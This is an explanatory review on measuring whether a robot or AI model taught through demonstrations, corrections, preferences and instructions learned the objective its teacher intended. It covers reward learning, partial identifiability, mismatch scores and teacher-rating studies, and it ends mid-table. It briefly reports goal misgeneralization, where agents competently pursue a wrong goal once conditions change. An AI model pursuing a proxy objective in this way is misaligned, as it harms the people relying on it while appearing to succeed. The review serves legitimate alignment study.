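# How to measure whether a taught robot or model learned the objective its teacher meant

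## The intended objective, the lessons and the learned objective

Interactive teaching changes what a robot or an AI model does without rewriting its program. A teacher shows the learner a task, pushes its arm, picks the better of two attempts or says what they want, and a learning algorithm turns that input into new behaviour. Teachers usually want the learner to do more than copy the lesson. For example, someone who guides a robot arm around a laptop also wants it to keep clear of laptops later, on another desk and with another cup. The intended objective is what the teacher wants the learner to pursue, in the lessons and beyond them. The learned objective is the one that best accounts for what the learner does afterwards. Checking whether the two match is hard because the intended objective is in the teacher's head and the learned one is often somewhere among the many numbers in a neural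 network.

Most teaching takes one of four forms. In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task or moves the robot through it by hand. In a correction, the teacher intervenes while the robot is already moving. A preference is the teacher's choice between two behaviours that the learner shows, and an instruction is a sentence such as "Stay away from my laptop". Some systems instead ask the teacher to score each attempt, for example 0 for a collision and 1 for a success. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) points out that people find it hard to score consistently, which is one reason to ask them for preferences instead.

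When people choose how to teach, they mix these forms and add others. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 participants videos of two simulated robots learning by trial and error, one cleaning a floor and one pushing a box of medication across a table, and asked how they would help. The 204 answers contained five kinds of signal: praise or blame, corrective advice, demonstration, information about the task or its surroundings, and deliberately holding back. Some participants wanted to protect the furniture, others to make the robot's movement slower or tidier, and others to teach it where the dirt was. A learner that treats every signal as evidence about the final goal will misread part of such a lesson. Silence is also ambiguous, because a teacher who doesn't react to something may not care about it or may not have noticed it.

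### Rewards, policies and regret

Robot researchers usually describe objectives in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by maximising a score. A trajectory is one complete course of behaviour, from start to end: one trip of a cup from shelf to table, say. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as the length of the path. A weight is a number that sets how much a feature counts. The reward function combines features and weights into a single number, higher for what the teacher wants more. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, write the task reward of a trajectory as a weighted sum:

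reward = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

When the features are things to avoid, it is simpler to use cost, which is reward with the sign reversed. A policy is the rule the learner uses to choose its action in each situation. A learner with a reward function gets its policy by searching for the behaviour with the highest total reward. Regret is how much worse the learner's behaviour is than the best available, scored by the intended objective rather than the learned one.

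To get from a lesson to weights, an algorithm treats the teacher's behaviour as evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) puts demonstrations, corrections, comparisons, language, and reward and punishment into one scheme. Each is a choice from a set of options, and the algorithm looks for the reward function that would make that choice likely. In a comparison the options are the two trajectories on show; in a demonstration they are all the trajectories the teacher could have produced. The usual assumption is that teachers pick better options more often, though not always, with a probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. From this assumption Losey and colleagues derive a short rule for physical corrections:

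new weights = old weights + α × (features of the path the push implies − features of the robot's planned path)

Here α is a positive number that sets the speed of learning. If a push brings the cup closer to the table, the weight on closeness to the table goes up.

In imitation learning, the robot copies the teacher's policy directly instead of learning a reward function. According to *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), imitation needs no model of the teacher, but it reproduces the teacher's mistakes and copes badly with changed conditions, whereas reward learning tries to capture why a behaviour is desirable. An imitator has no list of reward weights to inspect, and neither does a language model that has learned from example conversations, so their objectives have to be inferred from their behaviour.

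### A cup and a laptop

The running example is a simplified version of a task from Losey and colleagues, in which participants had to push away a robot arm that was carrying a cup over a laptop. In the simplified version, the robot chooses between two paths and scores each by a weighted sum of its length and its nearness to the laptop, with lower scores being better. The teacher intends the weights to be (1, 1), but the robot has learned (1, 0), so it counts length and ignores the laptop.

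| Situation | Path | Length | Nearness to laptop | Teacher's cost | Learner's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons | Short | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lessons | Detour | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Laptop moved | Short | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Laptop moved | Detour | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In every lesson, the short path also avoids the laptop. The learner takes it, the teacher approves, and regret stays at zero no matter how many lessons follow. Then somebody puts the laptop on the short path. The teacher would now prefer the longer path, which has a cost of 1.4, to the short path, which has a cost of 2.0. The learner still takes the short path, so its regret is 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6. Its weights are a proxy objective, which matches the intended objective in the lessons but differs from it elsewhere.

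### Why lessons fit many objectives

Nearness is zero in every lesson, so any weight on it fits, including 1, 0 and even −1, which would describe a robot drawn towards laptops. Moving the laptop rules out only some of these weights. A learner with weights (1, *w*) takes the detour whenever 1 + *w* is greater than 1.4, so every *w* above 0.4 passes the test. A learner with weights (1, 0.5) passes, although it gives the laptop only half the weight the teacher does. If the laptop is a little further away, so that the short path has a nearness of 0.6, the same learner fails. Its weights now give the short path a total of 1.3 and the detour 1.4, so it takes the short path. The teacher's weights give totals of 1.6 and 1.4, so the regret is 0.2.

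Realistic tasks allow far more possible objectives. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm carry a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A teacher might want more of, want less of or not care about each of five features, which already gives 242 possible preferences. A single curved path could mean that the teacher wants to protect the laptop, wants the mug near the person or prefers curved paths. Instructions can also be incomplete. "Stay away", for example, doesn't specify what to avoid. Hwang and colleagues therefore gave a language model the vague instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path for comparison, and prompted it to fill in the missing words. On six simple preferences, each involving a single feature, it recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. An ambiguous demonstration and an ambiguous instruction can thus narrow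 down the teacher's objective a good deal when combined, though not always correctly.

The same thing happens with language models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a small model on different synthetic documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical chats expressing those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on political questions. The chats fitted both values equally well, so the earlier documents determined which value each copy learned from them.

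More data of the same kind does not solve this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the ambiguity that remains even with unlimited data. Demonstrations cannot distinguish two reward functions that lead an expert to behave in exactly the same way, and noiseless comparisons cannot distinguish two that rank all trajectories alike. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls the reward functions that remain equally plausible the feasible set. If the teacher taught without error, the intended objective is in this set. Success in the lessons shows that the learned objective is in it too, but not that the two are the same.

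### Differences that never change behaviour

Some members of the feasible set use different numbers but produce the same behaviour. A learner with weights (2, 2) doubles every cost in the table and makes every choice the teacher would make. Potential shaping is another harmless change. Suppose the reward function also gives the robot 5 points whenever the cup crosses to the far half of the tabletop, deducts 5 whenever it crosses back, and deducts a final 5 when the cup arrives. These additions change the rewards along the way but cancel over any complete trip, so the best path stays the same. The word "divergence" is best kept for differences between the intended and the learned objective that would change behaviour in some situation, so these differences do not count.

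Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general test. The ambiguity left by a source of data is harmless for a given use, such as computing the best policy, if all reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same result in that use. In a fixed environment, many common kinds of data pass this test when the use is finding an optimal policy. Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because they reveal only an order. A teacher who prefers a cup set down safely to a cup handed over, and a cup handed over to a spilled one, has not revealed how large a risk of spilling is worth taking. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) likewise constructs pairs of reward functions that produce the same preferences between short stretches of behaviour but have different best actions.

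Two reward functions that make the same actions optimal in one environment may also stop doing so in another. Suppose a cup set down on a wobbly table is equally likely to stand or tip over. One reward function gives +1 for standing and −1 for tipping, and another gives the reverse. Both average zero, so the same actions are optimal under both. On a steadier table, where the cup stands nine times in ten, setting it down is worth 0.8 on average under the first and −0.8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the new environment works differently from the old one, a reward function that fitted the old data perfectly may make practically any behaviour optimal. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the outcome of an action, so it does not cover every way of writing a reward function. Still, it means that a claim that two reward functions lead to the same behaviour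 should always specify the situations in which they do.

### Incompetence and the wrong objective

Regret of 0.6 can have more than one cause. A robot with the correct weights (1, 1) would also carry the cup over the laptop if its motion planner could not compute a curved path. That robot needs a better planner, whereas the robot with weights (1, 0) needs a different lesson.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both failures in a single simulated agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order while an expert bot led the way. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe the penalties.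 This competent failure was worse than the first, because an agent that idles or moves at random usually scores near zero. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar case in which an agent that learned to collect a coin runs expertly to the wrong place once the coin has moved.

Shah and colleagues offer working definitions that separate what a system can do from the goal its behaviour fits. A system is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a changed prompt or some extra training data, quickly makes it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if we can view that behaviour as doing the corresponding task well without any tuning. Neither definition requires the system to represent the goal internally or to desire it. The learner has the wrong objective if it could achieve the intended goal in the new situation but its behaviour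 fits some other goal instead. In one of their examples, a language model had seen ten dialogues in which it had to ask for exactly two unknown numbers before working out a sum. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and then answered correctly. It had learned to ask at least one question before answering.

For the cup, the corresponding check is to tell the robot to take the detour, or to demonstrate it once or twice. If the arm then follows the curve smoothly, lack of skill was not the problem. The distinction between lacking skill and having learned the wrong objective is not always clear in practice, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out using the example of an image classifier that learned to call tumours malignant when a ruler appeared in the photograph. That classifier can accurately be described as either a competent ruler-detector or an incompetent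 diagnostician.

### What was meant, conveyed, acquired and believed

Researchers often use the word "alignment" for several different relations. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. For a taught learner, it helps to distinguish what the teacher meant, what the lessons conveyed, what the learner acquired, and what the teacher believes it acquired. In the cup example, the teacher meant (1, 1), the lessons conveyed only "take this path", the learner acquired (1, 0), and the teacher, after a run of perfect trips, believes it acquired (1, 1).

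A teacher's belief about whether a robot is learning can be wrong. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, analysed 20 studies by how often the robot actually updated and how often it appeared to. In three of them the robots followed a script and learned nothing, yet their gaze and responsiveness looked like learning, and the teachers adapted by exaggerating their movements, changing their demonstrations and adjusting their timing. Conversely, a robot may update at every step while the teacher notices nothing until its behaviour changes a lot. The sample is small and Dallas and colleagues call their effort preliminary, but a teacher's confidence plainly measures what the teacher believes, not what the robot has learned.

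Lessons may convey something the teacher never meant. A person who pushes a robot arm towards the table may tilt the cup by accident, and a learner that treats every aspect of the push as intentional will learn the tilt too. Losey and colleagues simulated a clumsy teacher who wanted the cup lower but kept pulling it towards their own body. When the robot learned from every feature that changed, the teacher had to intervene during 5.24 time steps on average, partly to undo the accidental lesson. When the robot updated only the feature that had changed most, the average fell to 3.56. A robot can also learn the wrong objective by interpreting corrections one at a time. In an example from *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), a person steers a two-armed robot holding a bag around an obstacle by moving one arm closer to the other, and the robot infers that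 the person wants the bag squeezed.

Even a flawless demonstration can differ from what the teacher wants. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 students in a driving simulator and later drove them around as passengers in four styles, one of which was secretly their own. The students tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, and they thought the style they preferred was how they drove. A car that had copied them perfectly would have learned what the lessons conveyed but not what they wanted. The study is small, but it leaves unclear whether the reference should be the objective a person demonstrates when driving or the one they prefer as a passenger. Losey and colleagues avoided this problem in their own user study. Because they had no access to participants' private preferences, they chose the objective themselves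 and showed participants the motion to aim for.

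## Recording what the teacher meant

To find a divergence, an experimenter needs a record of the intended objective, called the reference, to compare the learner with. The experimenter can either assign the teacher an objective, as Losey and colleagues did, or ask teachers what they want. The experimenter knows an assigned objective exactly, but it may not be what the teacher would have wanted. Asking gets the teacher's own objective, but the teacher may leave parts of it out, make up reasons afterwards or change their mind during the teaching.

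### Assigning an objective

When researchers assign a teacher an objective, they need to check that the teacher understands it. Otherwise, a learner might look wrong only because its teacher misunderstood. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, participants first learned how a simulated delivery task worked and what its reward function was. They then gave their preferences on 40 to 50 pairs of short stretches of behaviour and answered questions about the task. The researchers discarded the data of people who scored poorly on these questions, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The remaining teachers therefore understand their objective better than many people who will one day teach a robot at home.

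Even teachers who understand an assigned objective may not teach all of it. Saunders, Otero and Nehaniv (2007), in *Issues in Human/Robot Task Structuring and Teaching*, asked four people to teach a miniature robot to hold its gripper arm up normally and to lower it when a light shone on it. The robot recorded each situation along with the action the teacher put it through, and later repeated the action from the most similar recorded situation. The arm could be up or down and the light on or off, which made four situations to cover. All four teachers taught the same two, lowering the arm when the light came on and raising it when the light went off. Nobody taught the robot to keep its arm down while the light stayed on. In the test, the arm repeatedly went down and came straight back up, which surprised all four teachers.

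The experimenters' wording did not include keeping the arm down either, though a human pupil would have assumed it. A reference therefore has to specify the right behaviour for every situation in the test, including those where the learner should do nothing.

An assigned goal also leaves open how bad each kind of failure is. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 36 people the same goal of helping a robot learn the card game Set. A player must find three cards that are either all alike or all different in each of number, shape, colour and fill. The robot's moves followed a script, and participants scored each attempt from 1 to 10. They agreed about successes, which earned 9.87 on average, but differed about failures, because a wrong attempt can contain two of the three right cards or satisfy the rule in three of the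 four respects. Georgiou and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's scores and found that seven people gave credit only for following the rule, nine only for including the right cards, and 20 for both. In simulations, some of these scoring habits trained a learner significantly better than others. If a test includes imperfect behaviour, the reference has to specify which imperfections are worse.

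How an experimenter asks a question can also change the answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), participants compared stretches of driving in a game in which each move scored −1, a coin +1 and reaching the goal +50. Suppose one stretch of three moves picks up a coin while heading away from the goal, and another goes straight towards it. The first earns −2 and the second −3. Someone who adds up the points prefers the first, while someone who judges the quality of the decisions prefers the second, because the coin doesn't make up for the extra moves it will require. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues pushed people towards either way of choosing by showing them the relevant totals or by training them. Rewording the question alone had an effect in only some of the settings. The objective was the same throughout, so an experimenter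 who has assigned a reward function should use that function as the reference rather than the choices people make under it.

Assigning objectives to teachers works for testing whether an algorithm can recover known weights from human input, but it cannot show whether a robot learned what a person wanted. In the driving study by Basu and colleagues, students preferred to be driven more cautiously than they drove themselves. If an experimenter had told them which style to demonstrate, they would have looked like consistent teachers.

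### Asking the teacher

Teachers can write down what they want before the first lesson, think aloud while they teach, or explain themselves in an interview afterwards. A language model can also conduct the interview. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, prompted models to ask users open questions or invent revealing borderline cases. The answers were often more informative than instructions the users wrote themselves or examples they labelled. Users also reported that the interview took less effort and raised considerations they had not anticipated. These new considerations clearly help someone building a system, but they complicate measuring divergence, because a consideration that first occurred to the teacher in the interview cannot have shaped the lessons they had already given. Interviewing the teacher before the lessons avoids this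 problem.

People's statements are often incomplete. In another experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked participants to show a robot how to lay a table. One participant said, "Put the knife on the right hand side of the plate." Another said "Put the plate here" and then "And then the fork...", and showed the rest with her hands, so a transcript of her words would not record where the fork goes.

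Omissions matter more when the learner uses the teacher's words to decide what to ignore. In Hwang and colleagues' system, a language model reads the instruction and marks each part of the robot's situation as relevant or irrelevant. Training then pushes the reward function to give the same score however the irrelevant parts change. This keeps it from learning accidental patterns in the demonstrations. But if the teacher never mentions the laptop, and the language model fails to infer from the demonstration that it matters, the robot learns to ignore laptops.

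A teacher may also give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people chose the better of two AI answers and then justified the choice. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People did not notice 91% of these swaps. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the substituted answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. Justifications like this one looked the same as genuine ones in length and timing.

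The effect probably depends on how much people care. Participants in Wu's experiment were judging text they had never seen before, while in earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. Stated reasons can also be accurate. When Georgiou and colleagues interviewed their participants about how they had scored the robot, the explanations were consistent with the strategies fitted to the scores. Comparing what teachers say with what they do is a useful check on any elicited reference. If a teacher says the laptop matters but never moves the cup away from it, the experimenter knows the reference has a problem before looking at the learner.

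### When the objective changes during teaching

Some teachers do not fully know what they want until they see what the learner does. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine programmers who graded the output of a language model that picked out the names mentioned in tweets. They had to grade some outputs to work out the criteria they needed for grading. Five of them wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades, so consistent grades do not always reflect what the teacher thinks.

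When people revise their criteria after seeing a model's outputs, it is hard to tell whether they are discovering what they wanted all along or adjusting to what they saw. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this question about domain experts and lay users, who both refined and added criteria after reading outputs. The answer affects the measurement. Suppose a teacher wants the cup to stay 30 centimetres from the laptop, watches the arm pass at 10 centimetres on twenty trips without an accident, and concludes that 10 is fine. By the new standard, the robot no longer diverges from the teacher's objective, although its behaviour has not changed.

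Standards can also rise. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. It used only pairs of models that had stayed the same throughout, yet the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, which the website uses to identify users, so the arrival of harsher users did not fully explain the increase. But in 2024 the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner, so people's judgements of whether an answer is acceptable evidently change faster than their judgements of which answer is better.

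An experimenter can guard against both kinds of drift by dating every version of the stated objective and scoring the learner against both the earliest and the latest. The teacher can also judge a few of the same recordings again at the end, and if the verdicts differ, the teacher's standard has changed. Chen and colleagues did something similar on a large scale. They used votes on other models to estimate how harsh the judgments were each month, which cut the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

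### What a teacher intends in a single lesson

A teacher has an overall objective and also a purpose for each thing they do in a lesson, and the two are easy to confuse. Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021), in *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, had ten people teach a researcher, who was openly playing a robot, to build walls out of simulated blocks, and then labelled each instruction by its purpose: introducing a concept, adding to it, testing the robot, correcting it, or rephrasing the teacher's own words. The purpose was often unclear from the wording. After taking a block out of a finished wall, one participant said, "Feel free to try completing the wall." This was a test, and a learner that treated it as a new step in the procedure would have learned something the teacher never meant. Another participant scattered the blocks and said, "This is not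 a blue wall", to show the robot the limits of the concept.

Teaching styles differed so much that one person taught the task in 46 turns and another in 223. Participants gave 493 instructions and also thought aloud in 83 turns, which a careless analysis might count as teaching. To make sense of this, Ramaraj and colleagues borrow a distinction from SharedPlans, a theory of collaboration. A teacher can intend *that* something be the case, such as that the robot understands what a wall is, and can intend *to* do something, such as demonstrate one. Only the first kind of intention belongs in the reference, while the second helps explain why a particular lesson looks the way it does.

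Hilpert and colleagues developed a more detailed scheme, TOSS (triggers, objectives, signals and strategies), from their 204 written answers. A trigger is what the teacher notices, such as the robot wandering aimlessly. An objective is what the teacher wants to change, a signal is what the teacher communicates, and a strategy is the overall approach, such as coaching the robot, redesigning it or making its task easier. Teachers' objectives concerned one of three things, which were how the robot moves ("slow down a bit"), the results (such as not damaging the furniture) and what the robot should know (such as where the vases stand).

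The last type is hard to express as a reward function. A weighted sum can express a wish for slower movement or unbroken vases, because both wishes rank trajectories. A wish for the robot to know where the vases are does not rank trajectories, so comparing reward weights will not show whether the robot fulfils it. The answers also suggest that teachers may move from one type of objective to another as the robot improves, which is another reason to record their intentions more than once.

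Both studies are exploratory, and their researchers inferred intentions from what people said. Hilpert and colleagues gave their participants no way to intervene, because reacting to a robot's errors may distort a teacher's natural approach. But these participants described how they would teach, and they might behave differently with a live robot.

### The Mental Model Mismatch score

Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, turned the intention behind each lesson into a number. Their 150 participants taught a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle similar to sudoku, played with tokens of different colours, shapes and sizes. In each lesson the teacher laid out three tokens and typed an explanation of at most ten words, such as "I want to show the robot unique colors." The robot saw only the tokens.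 Three blue ones taught it the concept "blue", and three tokens of different colours taught it "unique colours". Meanwhile a language model matched the typed words to a list of the concepts the robot could learn. The score for the lesson was:

mismatch = 1 − (number of concepts both intended and learned ÷ number of concepts learned)

A score of 0 means a perfect match and 1 means a complete mismatch. A lesson that teaches nothing also scores 1, so the score alone does not distinguish a wasted lesson from a misleading one. The teacher received feedback based on the average score over all lessons so far.

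The paper works through three examples, which appear in the first three rows below. The fourth row is an added case.

| Teacher intended | Robot learned | Score by the formula | Score in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique colours | Unique colours | 0 | 0 |
| Unique shapes, unique colours | Unique colours | 0 | 0.5 |
| Large | Small | 1 | 1 |
| Unique colours | Unique colours, small | 0.5 | – |

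In the second row, the robot learned one concept, which the teacher had intended, so the formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0. The paper gives 0.5, which requires dividing by the two concepts the teacher intended instead of the one the robot learned. The printed formula therefore penalises learning concepts the teacher did not intend, but not failing to learn concepts the teacher did intend. With the cup and the laptop, the teacher intended two concerns, path length and the laptop, and the robot learned only path length, yet the formula would score this as a perfect match. Dividing by the number of intended concepts would catch this error but miss the extra concept in the fourth row, so a complete measure has to report both fractions.

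In the example with the large tokens, the teacher wanted to teach "large" but laid out three small tokens, which also happened to have three different colours and three different shapes. By the robot's rule, it should have learned "unique colours" and "unique shapes" as well as "small". The score would still be 1, even though the lesson conveyed two more things that the teacher had not mentioned.

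In the experiment, each participant had up to 25 lessons. Fifty received feedback based on the mismatch score, fifty learned only whether the robot had picked anything up, and fifty received no such feedback. On average they taught 10.52, 9.54 and 8.88 of the 13 concepts, respectively. The mismatch group clearly did better than the group without feedback (t(98) = 2.78, p = 0.003). Its lead over the group given plain performance feedback is much less certain. Richter and colleagues report a one-sided test with t(98) = 1.66, which only just passes the 5% threshold, and a two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.10.

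The experiment tested the score as a teaching aid, but not whether it accurately measures mismatch. Richter and colleagues attribute the advantage to withholding praise when a teacher has taught something by accident, which is probably right if the advantage is real. To validate the score as a measure, researchers would have to code the typed intentions by hand, compare their coding with the language model's, and check that teachers with low scores end up with robots that do what they wanted. The experiment's outcome measure cannot show whether the score is accurate, because it counts the concepts the puzzle requires, whether or not the teacher meant to teach them at the time.

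### Not caring or not showing

A teacher can type an intention only if they are thinking of it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses concerns that teachers forget or find too hard to demonstrate. For example, a teacher carrying a cup across a cluttered table may focus on keeping it upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. From these demonstrations, the robot cannot tell whether the teacher doesn't care how close the cup gets to the laptop or just neglected to consider it.

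The mathematics makes the difficulty plain. Merker and colleagues extend the usual model of a teacher, in which better trajectories are more likely, by adding an attention level for each feature:

probability of a trajectory ∝ exp(attention₁ × weight₁ × feature₁ + attention₂ × weight₂ × feature₂ + …)

Attention and weight appear only as a product. The product is zero for a teacher who gives the laptop a weight of 1 but does not attend to it, and also for an attentive teacher who gives it a weight of 0. Both teachers produce the same demonstrations with the same probabilities, so collecting more demonstrations will not distinguish them.

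But the demonstrations can reveal which features are in doubt, because people tend to hold steady what they are trying to control. Suppose that in five demonstrations the cup travels 9, 10, 11, 10 and 10 centimetres above the table, but passes the laptop at 10, 35, 20, 45 and 15 centimetres. The variance is 0.5 for height and 212.5 for distance to the laptop. These variances can't be compared directly, because some features naturally vary more than others. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate many teachers, some of whom control a given feature while others ignore it, and record how much the feature varies in each case. After a language model has removed features that few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork, the robot infers which set of neglected features would best explain the variances in the demonstrations.

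High variance in a feature suggests that the teacher either doesn't care about it or neglected it while demonstrating, so the robot has to ask. For example, it tells the teacher that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and requests more demonstrations that focus on it. It then learns from the combined set, using the new demonstrations for the laptop and the original ones for everything else.

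This test can expose a concern that the teacher handled inconsistently, but not one that never came up in the lessons. In the running example, nearness to the laptop was zero in every lesson, so its variance was zero too. To the robot, that would look the same as a feature the teacher had controlled carefully.

In simulation, a teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features: the distance to the laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table and the tilt of the cup. The robot then asked for up to five more demonstrations. When the teacher had neglected a single feature, targeted requests led to better rewards than requests about randomly chosen features, and the results came close to those of a robot that had been told which feature was missing. Neglecting the height above the table did little harm, because trajectories that were good in the other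 three respects were usually low enough.

In the study with people, 12 participants each taught a real Franka robot arm under three conditions: after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about, after watching it carry out its current plan, and with no guidance. Merker and colleagues scored the learned reward functions on a normalised scale. The score rose by 0.021 after the explanation, but fell by 0.016 after participants watched the robot and by 0.018 without guidance. Much of the difference came from how the algorithm used the demonstrations. When it treated all demonstrations alike, the score fell by 0.017 even after an explanation. When it assumed in every condition that teachers had focused on the right feature, the three conditions no longer differed significantly. The explanation was valuable largely because it justified that assumption, since people who had only watched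 the robot often misjudged which feature was the problem.

The experiment did not test the central distinction. Merker and colleagues told all participants that all four features mattered and reminded them before each condition, so no participant was indifferent to any feature. The explanation also always named the right feature, whereas a deployed robot would sometimes guess wrong. Finally, the question invites a demonstration without first asking whether the teacher cares about the feature. Merker and colleagues suggest adding that step.

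Participants also understood the question in two ways. When they heard that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some demonstrated a safe working distance and passed closer to the laptop than they had before. Others moved the cup as far away as they could. The spread of distances to the laptop was more than twice as wide as without guidance, and the spread of distances to a person was more than four times as wide. All the participants had the same assigned objective, which was to stay away from electronics and people, with no distance specified.

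## Teachers' ratings and interviews after teaching

Once an experimenter has a reference, the easiest way to check the learner against it is to ask the teacher, who knows the intended objective best. But teachers cannot see the learned objective, so they judge it from the behaviour they have watched. In the running example, the teacher has watched a series of perfect trips and would sincerely report that the robot had learned to carry the cup as they wanted.

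### What questionnaires and interviews ask

Teachers usually rate a statement such as "the robot learned my objective" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Many questionnaires instead cover related matters, such as how easy or demanding the teaching was. In *CRED* (2026), which presents a method for learning rewards from comparisons, participants rated the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" and filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. A teacher can answer both favourably while the robot learns the wrong objective, so the study needed a separate measure of what the robot learned, the correlation between the learned and the true reward functions.

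Trust questionnaires are a less direct measure of whether the robot learned the intended objective. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) adapted two established ones, the Trust Perception Scale-HRI and the Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration scale. The items of the second agreed closely with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.95. This measure of internal consistency has a maximum of 1, and values from about 0.7 count as acceptable. The scale is therefore internally consistent, but a teacher could still give top marks for trust to a robot that ignores laptops.

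More specific items are easier to check. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. After each turn, participants rated how well they thought the robot knew where each object belonged. An experimenter can compare each rating with the robot's actual belief about that object, and may find that a teacher is right about the fork but wrong about the cup. Mirenzi and Admoni report how well the robot learned but not how accurate these ratings were.

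In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer works from a list of topics but follows up on the answers, so teachers can explain how they reached a judgement and raise matters that the questionnaire doesn't cover. In *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023) collected a survey after each of 200 teaching sessions and interviewed their 40 participants at the end, but left the analysis of both to later publications. They also point out that in most earlier studies of how people teach robots, the robot did not learn from the teaching. Researchers can't use those studies to check a teacher's opinion against what the robot learned.

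### Ratings beside measured learning

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, collected both kinds of evidence. Ten students used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks. In each task, something prevented them from showing what they wanted. In one, moving the arm across the table also tilted the coffee cup it was carrying. A robot that assumes its teacher could have given any demonstration will treat the tilt as intentional, because someone who wanted the cup upright would have kept it upright. Their method compares the demonstration only with alternatives the person could easily have produced, such as noisier movements or ones with fewer joystick inputs. Those alternatives spill even more coffee, so the robot infers that the teacher was trying not to spill.

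Jonnavittula and Losey compared a new algorithm with two alternatives that learned from the same demonstrations. They measured how far the learned weights were from the true ones, and the regret of the resulting behaviour. They also showed participants what the robot had learned and asked, among other things, how confident they were that it had learned their objective. The new algorithm came closest to the true weights, had low regret and received significantly higher ratings than either alternative (p < 0.01).

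Ratings and measurements were likely to agree in this study because participants watched the robot perform the tasks they had just taught, and they could see a wrong objective in the tilt of a cup. The agreement is also only between averages for each method, since the paper reports no correlation between individual ratings and individual errors. All ten participants could have rated the best method 6 and the worst 3 without being able to tell a well-taught robot from a badly taught one that used the same method.

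In a newer study, the two kinds of evidence did not match. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, gave 12 people the objectives for a coffee-carrying robot and had them choose one trajectory from each of ten pairs per task. The robot started from simulated demonstrations that had neglected either the laptop or the person beside the table. Merker and colleagues tested two improvements, separately and together. The first gave the robot better starting estimates by keeping what the demonstrations showed about well-taught features and discarding what they seemed to show about the neglected one. Participants could notice this change only through its effect on which pairs the robot showed them. The second was a sentence that named the neglected feature and asked participants to focus on it.

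| Improvement | Learned reward | Workload (0–100) | Mean preference rank (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Better starting estimates | Higher | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanation | Higher, by about as much | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | Highest | 17.2 | 2.08 |

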